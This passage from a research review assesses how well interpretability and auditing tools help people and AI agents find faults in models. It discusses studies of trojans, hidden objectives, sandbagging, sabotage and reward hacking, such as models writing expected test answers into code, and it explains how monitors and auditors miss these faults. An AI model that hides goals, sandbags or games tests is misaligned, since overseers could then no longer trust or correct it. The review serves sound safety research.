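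Their last argument is mathematical. Let *f*(*x*) be a unit's activation on image *x*, and suppose that feature visualization works perfectly and finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, *f*ₘₐₓ and *f*ₘᵢₙ. Someone who wants to predict the activation on a new image can always guess the midpoint, and will be wrong by at most

(*f*ₘₐₓ − *f*ₘᵢₙ) / 2.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of reading the two pictures guarantees a smaller error if all one knows about the unit is that it belongs to a neural network. Any unit could share its two extremes with another that behaves very differently in between.

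The theorem concerns the worst case, so the pictures may still help with most units in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside real examples from the data. Researchers already name a sparse autoencoder's features from real examples, and DECODE partly addresses the objection that extremes are uninformative by mixing weakly and strongly activating passages. But Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which others manipulated real examples too, so these are not a complete safeguard.

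### Real photographs against generated pictures

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can use feature visualizations. Participants saw two photographs and had to choose the one that strongly activated a particular detector in an image classifier, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. To help them choose, they also saw reference images of what the detector responds to most and least. These were either pictures generated with a method published by Olah and colleagues or real photographs from a large collection.

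In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82% of cases with generated pictures and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. With photographs, they were also more confident when they were right, and answered almost four seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the generated pictures. Detectors that researchers had selected as especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

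A second experiment with 23 people replicated the main result and tested some explanations for it. Experts and laypeople did about equally well, and the amount of information mattered more than expertise. With a single reference image, participants were right 73% of the time for photographs and about 65% for generated pictures.

The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because participants were also judging photographs. Someone could match two pictures of dogs without understanding what the detector responds to. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are supposed to help people understand how networks treat real images. That is a good reason to have participants judge photographs, but they could still have matched them by general resemblance. The researchers also chose pairs with extremely high and extremely low activations, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than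 to what a user would achieve on typical images.

Supporters of feature visualization argue that it isolates the cause of an activation. Photographs of dogs contain both eyes and faces, so they can't show which of the two activates a detector, whereas a generated picture might show only an eye. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim with a task that made resemblance less useful than in the previous experiment. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each partly covered by a plain square. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the detector's activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the detector more strongly.

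This study was much larger, with 323 paid online participants and more than 12,000 judgements. Each participant saw only one kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Generated pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, photographs with all but one patch blurred, or a mixture of photographs and generated pictures | 66–67% |

People who saw no reference images still did better than chance, presumably because they guessed that covering the main object matters. Generated reference images raised scores by seven percentage points, but so did ordinary photographs. The two lead researchers, who took the test as experts, also did about equally well with every kind of reference image.

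Photographs, the simpler alternative, were clearly more helpful than generated pictures in one task and equally helpful in the other, so whether photographs are better depends on the task. Generated pictures were more helpful than a blank screen in both tasks, so a researcher who made only that comparison would have reported success.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) describes similar experiments on networks that differed in size, training data, design and training method. None of these factors improved people's understanding of single units. This gives little reason to expect frontier models to organize their knowledge more clearly just because they are more capable. However, the experiments covered only single units in image models, and sparse autoencoders are meant to improve on single units.

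### Transparent models and the mistakes people miss

Predicting a detector's activation is a narrow skill, whereas most uses of a model require people to decide whether to accept its answer. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, data scientists trusted their tools too much even when the tools represented the model exactly. But the study had no group that saw the same model without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations improved or worsened the data scientists' judgment.

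*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) describes a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's full calculation on the screen, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The number of inputs also varied. Because the models behaved identically, any difference between the groups must have come from the display.

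Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output for a new apartment, but they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them. The published version, from 2021, adds that people who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake by the model. The extra numbers probably distracted them from whatever was unusual about the apartment.

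This is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes transparency will make oversight work. Participants who had a faithful explanation of a very simple model missed errors that people without the explanation caught. The participants weren't experts, and an auditor has more time and more reason to be suspicious. Even so, the result is a strong argument for testing whether people detect errors, because testing whether they understand the model would have missed the problem.

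### Ordinary charts that hide flaws in the data

Even a chart of a single column of numbers can hide a fault. *Looks Good To Me* (Correll, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested three common charts that analysts use to check data before building a model. A histogram counts values in bins, a density plot draws a smooth curve through them, and a dot plot shows each value as a partly transparent dot.

Each participant saw 20 small charts of 50 values, arranged like a police line-up. Nineteen showed random samples from the same bell-shaped distribution. The remaining chart had a spike of identical values, a gap where values were missing, or a clump of outliers. This flaw affected 10, 15 or 20 of the 50 values. Participants knew what kind of flaw to look for and had to pick one chart, so a random guess would be right 5% of the time.

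Thirty participants did well enough in training to be included, and on average they found the flawed chart in 48.6% of cases. Individual scores ranged from 11% to 85%. Participants found 59% of the spikes, 49% of the outliers and 39% of the gaps. Overall, they found the most flaws with density plots (57%) and the fewest with histograms (41%).

The most useful finding for toolmakers is that default settings can hide features of the data. A widely used rule for histograms, then the default in the statistics program R, gave seven bins for these data. Participants found gaps only 7% of the time with seven bins, barely better than guessing, compared with 36% with 14 bins. But no setting was best for everything. The smoother default curve in density plots hid spikes and gaps but made outliers easier to see.

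Correll and colleagues also wrote a program that searches through reasonable-looking settings for the ones that hide a flaw best. The settings it found almost completely hid a spike of ten identical values in all three kinds of chart, without any falsified data. An auditor who examines a model through its developer's dashboard should therefore be able to change the settings, and should do so even when nothing looks wrong.

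The experiment differs from real work in ways that make flaws both easier and harder to spot. Analysts normally have one chart instead of 20, and they often know a lot about their data. But nobody tells them that there is a flaw, let alone which kind. Expectations can also make people less observant. *Data Guards* (2024) cites a study by Yanai and Lercher in which people who approached a dataset with a specific hypothesis were less likely to notice dramatic flaws in it. Most of the experts in the case reports had a hypothesis or at least a question, and an auditor who strongly suspects one behaviour may overlook another.

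Correll and colleagues point out that participants in their test could choose the wrong chart either because the flawed chart looked normal (a miss) or because a normal chart looked flawed (a false alarm). The test can't separate the two because participants always had to pick exactly one chart.

### DiLLS and the failures of agent teams

Unlike these experiments, the one Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *DiLLS* used an interactive tool for inspecting a modern AI system. The tool, also called DiLLS, is for developers who want to find out why a team of language model agents failed at a task. It covers systems with an orchestrator, such as Magentic-One, which E4 examined with InconLens.

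DiLLS divides a run into three levels, an idea that Sheng and colleagues took from a psychological theory of human activity. The top level is a table of the orchestrator's plans, with the steps in each plan and whether they succeeded. The middle level lists what the agents did to complete each step. The bottom level is the original log. To fill the upper levels, DiLLS prompts the language model to describe what it planned, why a plan changed and whether each operation made progress.

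The twelve developers in the experiment had each worked on at least one multi-agent project. Sheng and colleagues ran Magentic-One on 50 questions from GAIA, a standard test of AI assistants, and chose four that it had answered wrongly. One question asked what an acronym stands for, where the acronym appears in a US government glossary and is also the name of a New Testament book.

Each developer diagnosed one failed run with DiLLS and a different one with a plain version that showed the same log in chronological order. Because everyone tried both conditions (a *within-subjects* design), differences in skill between developers matter less. The study used four runs, and each developer received one of the twelve possible ordered pairs, so every run appeared equally often in both conditions. Developers had 20 minutes for each run, after a tutorial and 15 minutes of practice with DiLLS.

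| Result | DiLLS | Plain logs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of failures reported | 3.67 | 2.25 |
| Mean confidence, out of 5 | 4.50 | 3.42 |
| Failures that all three developers with the same run and tool reported | 58% | 20% |
| Failures that only one of the three reported | 17% | 50% |

The differences in the number of failures and in confidence were statistically significant (*p* < 0.05 on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two results). Developers also rated the work as less demanding with DiLLS. The advantage was clearest for planning failures, such as an impractical plan or a step the agents skipped, probably because a reader of the plain log has to scroll back and forth to compare the plan with what happened.

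This experiment is better than most in the VIS4ML literature. It has a fair baseline, real logs and users with relevant experience, and it measures what people did as well as what they thought of the tool. The evaluation of InconLens, by contrast, had no comparison group.

But nobody knew how many of the reported failures were real. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no *ground truth*, an established list of correct answers, because they considered diagnosis too dependent on each person's experience and opinions. They asked developers to support every reported failure with evidence from the run and to suggest a remedy, which probably prevented careless guesses, but they had no time to try any of the remedies.

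The tool may have produced some of the higher agreement, whether or not the reports were correct. Three people who start from the same summary, with the same steps marked as failed, may agree because they all believed the summary, whereas three people who read the raw log form largely separate opinions. The developers' confidence isn't evidence of correctness either, since it measures only how they felt about their answers.

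In one session, a developer noticed that an updated plan had achieved no more than the previous one, although DiLLS marked it as progress. She opened the details and concluded that the agents had judged their own progress without considering everything they had already found. A developer who trusted the marker would have missed the mistake. An auditor who trusted it would have the same problem with an agent that had a reason to exaggerate its progress.

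### Why a count of reported failures is not enough

If a tool makes people more willing to report faults but no better at recognizing them, they will report more real faults and more false ones. To distinguish this from a real improvement, researchers need both the *hit rate*, which is the share of real faults that an inspector reports, and the *false alarm rate*, which is the share of sound items that the inspector reports as faulty.

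Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, combines the two into a measure called *d′* ("d prime"):

*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for larger proportions and negative for smaller ones. The theory assumes that each item seems more or less suspicious to the inspector. Impressions of sound items follow one bell curve, and impressions of faulty items follow another of the same width but further to the right. The distance between the two curves is *d′*. The inspector reports every item that seems more suspicious than some threshold, and lowering the threshold raises both rates but leaves *d′* unchanged.

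Take two inspectors. The first reports 80% of real faults but also 40% of sound items:

*d′* = *z*(0.80) − *z*(0.40) = 0.84 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.09.

The second reports 60% of real faults and 20% of sound items:

*d′* = *z*(0.60) − *z*(0.20) = 0.25 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.09.

They are equally good at telling faulty items from sound ones; the first just has a lower threshold. Both now receive a log of 100 steps, ten of which are faulty.

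| | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults reported | 8 | 6 |
| Sound steps reported as faults | 36 | 18 |
| Total reports | 44 | 24 |

The first inspector reports 83% more failures than the second, while developers reported 63% more failures with DiLLS than with plain logs. A lower threshold for reporting failures could therefore produce a difference as large as the one Sheng and colleagues found, even if the tool did not improve anyone's judgement. The count alone can't rule this out, although nothing indicates that it happened, and the requirement to show evidence makes it less likely.

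If missing a dangerous behaviour is far worse than investigating a false alarm, an audit team may prefer the first inspector's lower threshold. The team would still want to know that the two extra hits came with 18 extra false alarms, and that it could have had much the same result by telling the second inspector to be less cautious.

The experiments with image detectors avoid this problem because every question had two possible answers, only one of them right, so participants couldn't score higher by saying "yes" more often. Someone diagnosing a log, however, decides how many faults to report, and researchers can calculate a false alarm rate only if they include material they know is sound. All four runs in the DiLLS experiment had ended in a wrong answer, so no developer could mistake a successful run for a failed one.

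Adding successful runs would be an easy improvement, though a run can reach the right answer despite a fault. A full list of the faults in each log is harder to obtain, because experts may disagree about what counts as one. Researchers can avoid much of that disagreement by inserting faults themselves.

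## Tests with deliberately planted faults

Researchers who train a fault into a model know what an inspector should find, so they can check whether the inspector's answer is right. Case reports rarely allow this check. E3 found a real fault in his stuck network, but nobody knows whether he missed others.

When researchers plant faults in a model, they can count the ones a search misses because they have a complete list of what they planted. With natural faults, they can usually check only the ones they find. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes SNAFUE, a program that searches a large collection of photographs for ones that fool an image classifier when pasted into another picture. For example, the classifier mistook envelopes for cartons when a cat was pasted on. Casper and colleagues tested each pasted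 picture on 50 images and found hundreds of such weaknesses, but they could not tell how many the search had missed.

### Trojans in image classifiers

A *trojan* is a planted link between a particular feature of the input, called the trigger, and a wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image classifier to find out which interpretability methods help people discover them. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into photographs, such as a smiley that made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as wood grain, applied to the whole image. These eight worked at least 82% of the time. The other four were everyday objects and worked less reliably. A fork in a photograph made the classifier answer "cicada" about 31% of the time.

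The researchers first gave 16 saliency methods an image containing a pasted trigger and measured how well the area each method coloured matched the trigger. Most of the methods did little or no better than a simple program that outlines edges. This is a poor result for such an easy task, since a user who already has an image with the trigger in it has little left to find.

Nine other methods needed no such image. They generate or select pictures that push the classifier towards a chosen answer, and researchers hope these pictures will resemble the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the ten best pictures for every trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

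No single method got people above 50%. SNAFUE, two related methods and one version of feature visualization were among the best, while other versions of feature visualization were among the worst. Pictures of what individual neurons inside the network respond to helped less than pictures of what its output responds to, probably because the inner neurons also respond to many things unrelated to the trojan. None of the methods worked for the visual styles. Combining all nine methods gave the highest score, but the margin was not statistically significant.

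The best methods gave people useful information, since people using them picked the right answer about four times as often as they would have by guessing. But the questionnaire included the right answer among its eight options, and an auditor has no such list. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly, which may make them much easier to find than natural faults. On the other hand, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and specialists with more time might have done better.

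The following year, the test became a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) set 49% as the score to beat, the best result for any method in the earlier test. One team set a new record by improving one of the earlier methods. Entrants could also use any method to look for four trojans that the organizers had kept secret, whose triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three and one found only the spoon.

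Both entries that found all four planted faults compared the faulty classifier with a clean one. Angus Nicolson's entry measured how strongly each classifier reacted to a long list of concepts and picked out those that strongly affected the faulty classifier but not the clean one. This works very well when a clean version exists. A company can often compare a model with an earlier version, though that version may have the same fault, and an outside auditor may have nothing to compare the model with.

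These two tests are now mainly of historical interest. They used image classifiers, and every secret trigger was an everyday object that can be named in a word or two. A language model's fault may be a tendency that shows only over a long conversation, and an inspector has to describe it without a list of options.

### The hidden goal and the four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind on a language model, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things they score highly by mistake. They also trained it not to reveal this goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal, which is why Marks and colleagues call the exercise a *blind auditing game*.

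Three of the four teams found the goal. They had access to the model's internals and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the training data and unusual ways of prompting the model. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. This suggests that access matters, but one team is a very small sample. The successful teams had both kinds of access, so it is also unclear how much each kind helped.

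The game is also hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer cannot play again and there are few expert auditors to replace it. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore built AI agents to play instead, as they describe in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). An agent can start afresh as often as needed, so researchers can compare its success rates with and without a tool over many attempts.

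Their investigator agent found the hidden goal in 13% of its attempts. It tended to fixate on an early idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. More attempts alone could produce a gain of that size. If the attempts were independent, four of them would include at least one success

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43,

or 43% of the time, although somebody would still have to recognize which of the four answers was right. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, however, so it might do worse on a new one.

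### AuditBench and its 56 models

Testing a tool on a single hidden goal can't show whether it works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They used two methods to plant the behaviours and two to train the models not to admit them, with one model for each combination.

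Some of the behaviours are easy to notice, such as flattering the user or growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic employees, and a third writes programs that contain the expected test answers and presents the programs as real solutions.

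The investigator was also an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it in 13 configurations. In one it could only chat with the model it was investigating, and in each of the others it also had one of 12 tools. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them to be right. Each configuration was run 16 times on every model, for 896 runs per configuration.

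| What the agent had besides chat | Type of tool | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Nothing | – | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three tools, without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
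| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools change how the auditor prompts the model. In *text completion*, the model continues a piece of plain text outside any chat. In *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. These tools helped the agent only when a second language model wrote many different inputs, ran them all and returned the results, an arrangement Sheshadri and colleagues call *scaffolding*. The second model's work did not count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens, so part of the advantage may come from trying many more prompts.

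White-box tools did worse than these three. SAEs and the *logit lens*, which translates activity in a middle layer into the words the model seems likely to output, gave little benefit overall. The strongest white-box tools were one type of steering and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Each beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. Honesty steering, which was meant to make the model more truthful, made the agent much less successful.

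SAEs helped in some cases. One model was hostile to AI regulation but showed it only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. With SAEs it succeeded in eight, because the active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about those subjects. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools.

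These results are a fair test of the SAE tool that Sheshadri and colleagues built, but a less complete test of SAEs in general. The tool showed features from a single layer, recorded while the model answered 50 general questions. A behaviour that appears only when somebody mentions Russia might not be detectable from those answers. An auditor who could choose the questions might learn more from the same SAE.

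The scoring was also generous. An agent that listed ten common worries about AI without investigating anything might match some of the 14 behaviours. This matters little for comparing the tools, because the same rule applied to all of them, but 58% is not the rate at which the agent would reach a correct verdict. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the agent could not raise a false alarm about a sound one. AuditBench therefore measures how often an agent finds planted behaviours much better than it measures whether the agent can tell a faulty model from a sound one. The DiLLS experiment had the same limitation, because every run in it had failed.

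### The same tools on differently trained models

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways because they suspected the method would affect the results, and the effect was very large. In *transcript distillation*, the model learns from thousands of conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, it learns from 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour, such as reports of evaluations in which someone observed it.

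Models trained on documents were much easier to audit. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and in 82.6% on those with the stronger training. Its overall rate across the four equal-sized groups was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The tool suits faults planted through documents, since a model that learned its behaviour that way may well reproduce such a document when asked to continue plain text.

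The pattern was similar for white-box tools. With the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and by 3.8 on conversation-trained models.

The agent's average success rate was lowest, at 22.2%, in the group that combined training on conversations with the stronger training against confession. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Someone who had tested only this group would have given up on all the tools, even though several looked excellent on document-trained models. Nobody knows which group is more like a future frontier model with a fault that nobody planted.

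### Why useful evidence did not always help the agent

Before the full test, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful clues about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in this check did not help the agent. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and suggest three reasons for it.

*Agents under-use good tools.* When the agent had text completion without a helper, it did not call the tool at all in two thirds of the runs. It succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours in document-trained models that text completion with a helper reliably revealed. The agent used prefilling more often, but it tended to choose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, so the answers revealed nothing new.

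*Agents have trouble telling useful evidence from misleading evidence.* Petri holds long test conversations with a model and summarizes the worrying ones. Agents that read these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as a desire for self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Honesty steering also misled agents, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agents followed up these false confessions.

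Petri's summaries helped with some behaviours, raising success from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on models that give in to users who are wrong. But they lowered it from 60 to 37 on models that withhold information to protect animals. A tool can therefore contain good evidence and still lower success if it distracts the investigator from something they would have found without it.

*Agents fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis.* For the model that writes test answers into its programs, the SAE tool showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. This feature is close to the hidden behaviour, but the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. They had the same problem with ordinary text, mistaking a model's growing enthusiasm for flattery even though one of Petri's summaries described it quite directly. In Sacha and colleagues' account of visual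 analytics, the agents had a finding but did not reach the insight.

Scaffolding mostly deals with under-use, because the helper does the work that the agent neglects. It is less obvious what would help with the other two problems. More evidence could make the noise worse, and an agent that cannot think of the right hypothesis may not recognize the evidence for it.

### Whether people have the same difficulties

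The investigator in AuditBench was an AI limited to a small number of words, so its success rates are weak evidence of how well a person would do. Anthropic reported that its auditing agents shared some failings with human auditors but struggled where people would not, for example with keeping track of a long investigation. It therefore makes sense to look for evidence about people for each of the three reasons.

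There is little direct evidence that human auditors under-use their tools, but there is better evidence on noise. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blind team of three or four people had to decide which of five models were hiding some of their abilities. Two were, and some of the three sound models had harmless quirks meant to distract the team.

After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two faulty models, missed the other and flagged all three sound ones. Coin flips would have averaged 2.5 correct answers. A white-box measure had correctly identified one faulty model, but it also raised false alarms, and the team found its results hard to trust. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution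 that one team and a handful of models are too few to estimate a success rate. But the game shows why such a test should include sound models, since a team that flags most models would score well if all of them were faulty.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a person did better than an AI. Three of five models had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work but had not been trained to conceal it. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations with each model and wrote a report. One human auditor, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly, which guessing would achieve about 3% of the time.

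The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations had nearly always recorded the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of notes into one summary. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Summaries of agent logs also lose evidence this way, so the result supports reading some of the original record. However, the test involved only one expert looking for faults that nobody had tried to hide, so it doesn't prove that people are generally better at forming hypotheses.

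AI assistance can also narrow what people look for. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to provoke failures in a shopping assistant, with and without help from AI agents. The help raised the average success rate of their attempts from 4.0% to 14.2% and led individuals to try a wider range of approaches. But the suggestions steered what some of them tried next, much as Petri's summaries steered the agent in AuditBench. Like the data scientists who over-trusted their charts, many participants accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. Nobody had planted the failures, so Park and colleagues could not count how many the participants missed.

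Shenoy, Zang and colleagues reported a harder test in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (November 2026). The 25 human auditors, who had AI help, could hardly tell research records with planted flaws from sound ones. The best AI models probably did somewhat better.

People evidently have trouble with noise too, and some follow an AI's suggestions too readily. It is unclear whether a better display would help. The AuditBench agent received its evidence as text, so its poor results with SAEs are not evidence against visual tools for people. A useful experiment would give human auditors the same SAE features in two forms, as a plain list and as linked views where they could group features and open the underlying passages.

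### How well planted faults stand in for natural ones

The value of these tests depends on planted faults being reasonably similar to the faults that models acquire in ordinary training. Planted faults may well be easier to find. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding by Minder and colleagues that such training changes a small part of the model's internal activity in ways that are easy to read. A fault that develops gradually, along with everything else a model learns, might leave a fainter trace.

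Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a behaviour affects how easily tools detect it. (A *model organism* is a model with a deliberately planted behaviour, by analogy with the laboratory mouse.) They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They planted each quirk using seven training methods, adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally often with each. Differences in how easily a tool detected the quirk should therefore come mainly from the training method, not from the strength of the behaviour.

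How easily a quirk could be detected varied widely with the training method. Quirks that the researchers mixed into a stage of the model's ordinary training were usually among the hardest to detect with activation oracles or steering. The researchers also trained a second set of models on the outputs of the first, which passed the quirk on. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% in the second set. No training method consistently produced the easiest quirks to detect, since the order changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model.

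The strongest results in these experiments generally required comparing the model with one that lacked the quirk, and the two best entries in the SaTML competition also had this advantage. SAEs gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results. However, their models had only about a billion parameters, while those in AuditBench had 70 billion. The same comparison could turn out differently on large models with more serious faults.

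Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the game with five models, where the people who planted the faults were trying to defeat the auditors. The success rate on planted faults could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on real faults, by an unknown amount, and should not be treated as an upper limit.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that the most common auditing games measure how much a tool helps with planted behaviours, and that it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking planted models for realism as well as for the intended behaviour, and finds that its criteria correlate with how auditable the models are. That correlation comes from models that answered medical questions, and it doesn't establish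 that greater realism caused the difference. New auditing methods also need testing on a wide range of models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that reveals hidden behaviours through a small amount of extra training, without the auditor having to know what triggers them. The method has worked in controlled settings but still needs to be compared with other auditing methods.

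For now, planted faults are more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how an audit of a real model will go. If one tool beats another across many behaviours and several ways of planting them, that is a good reason to prefer it. A tool that fails on most of the planted faults needs strong evidence from other sources before anyone relies on it.

Developers could also test tools on natural faults they have already found. They would give auditors a version of the model from before anyone noticed the fault and see whether the tool leads them to it. As with a planted fault, the developers would know the answer in advance. Such a test would still favour faults that people are able to find, because it could not include those that nobody has noticed.

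## Experiments on interfaces for human feedback and control

In the tests with planted faults, the inspectors' decisions did not change the model. Raters who compare a model's outputs during training do affect it, because developers train the model on their choices.

### Five stages of a feedback interface

Shi's reference model divides a feedback interface into five stages. In *data sampling*, the system picks which of the AI model's outputs a person will see. *Visual transformation* turns them into a form that is easier to judge, and the *interactive display* shows the result, usually with a way to return to the original output. The person explores and compares the outputs during *analysis and interaction*, then gives *feedback*, which the system converts into training data.

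For InstructGPT, the basis for ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers had raters rank four to nine answers at a time instead of comparing two. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36. Because each answer appears in several pairs, the researchers trained on all the pairs from a prompt together to reduce overfitting.

Shi's scheme has no stage for checking whether human feedback is correct. Each experiment on a feedback interface therefore needs its own standard for a correct judgement, and some standards are much better than others.

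### Choosing between groups of robot movements

Pairwise comparison is slow. Teaching a simulated robot to walk forward can take more than 700 comparisons, and the rater cannot choose which movements to compare. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets the rater choose between whole groups of movements.

Either way, the system trains a reward model on pairs. If *R*(*A*) and *R*(*B*) are the rewards it predicts for two movements, the probability that a person prefers *A* is

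*e*^*R*(*A*) / (*e*^*R*(*A*) + *e*^*R*(*B*)).

Predicted rewards of 2 for *A* and 1 for the other option imply that people will prefer *A* about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to fit people's actual choices.

The system groups movements by comparing the robot's joint angles and positions over time. Like DQNViz, it uses dynamic time warping, so a slow hop can match a fast one. The grouping is hierarchical: each movement starts as its own group, and the system repeatedly merges the most similar groups. Kompatscher and colleagues also tried mapping the movements with PCA and t-SNE and finding groups on those maps. In ten test cases, the movements within these groups varied significantly more in true reward than those within the hierarchical groups, so the groups would have been harder to judge as a whole.

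The user sees the groups as a ring. Its innermost segments are single movements, and the outer layers are larger and larger groups. Clicking on a segment loads its videos into a second view, where the user can remove an outlier or move it to the other group before choosing the better group. Coloured lines across the ring show past comparisons. Grey lines suggest new ones, based on how much three separately trained reward models disagree. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score for a suggestion is

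*v*(between) / (*r* × *v*(within)),

where each *v* is an average disagreement, between the two groups or within them, and *r* is the size of the larger group divided by that of the smaller. The ring doesn't show the predicted rewards, because they might influence the user's choice.

A choice between groups of *m* and *n* movements becomes max(*m*, *n*) training pairs, with every movement in at least one. If the user prefers a group of eight to a group of five, the reward model receives eight pairs. An earlier tool, CLRVis, used all *m* × *n* pairs, which would be 40 here. When Kompatscher and colleagues tried that, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. The user compared the groups as wholes, so the eight pairs aren't eight separate judgements. If the preferred group includes a poor movement, the reward model may learn the wrong order from its pair.

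Kompatscher and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated user, a program that compared movements by their true reward plus random error. The program made 400 comparisons in each of six tasks.

| How the simulated user compared movements | Average training pairs | Average result when all methods supplied equally many pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One pair at a time | 400 | 0.58 |
| Groups suggested by the system | 1,209 | 0.00 |
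| Groups found by exploring | 690 | 0.92 |

Exploring led to a higher average reward than single pairs in all six tasks, though the gain ranged from about 1% in the easiest tasks to more than sixfold for a walking robot. Kompatscher and colleagues report a statistically significant overall improvement of 69%, but this percentage is hard to interpret because they rescaled the rewards to a scale with an arbitrary zero.

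The last column, which is on a similar scale, suggests that much of the benefit came from having more pairs. With equal numbers of pairs, exploring was no longer significantly better than single pairs (*p* = 0.08), and the system's own suggestions were significantly worse. The simulated explorer also had an unrealistic advantage because it looked up the groups' true rewards to find a good spread of comparisons, whereas a person has to estimate them by watching videos.

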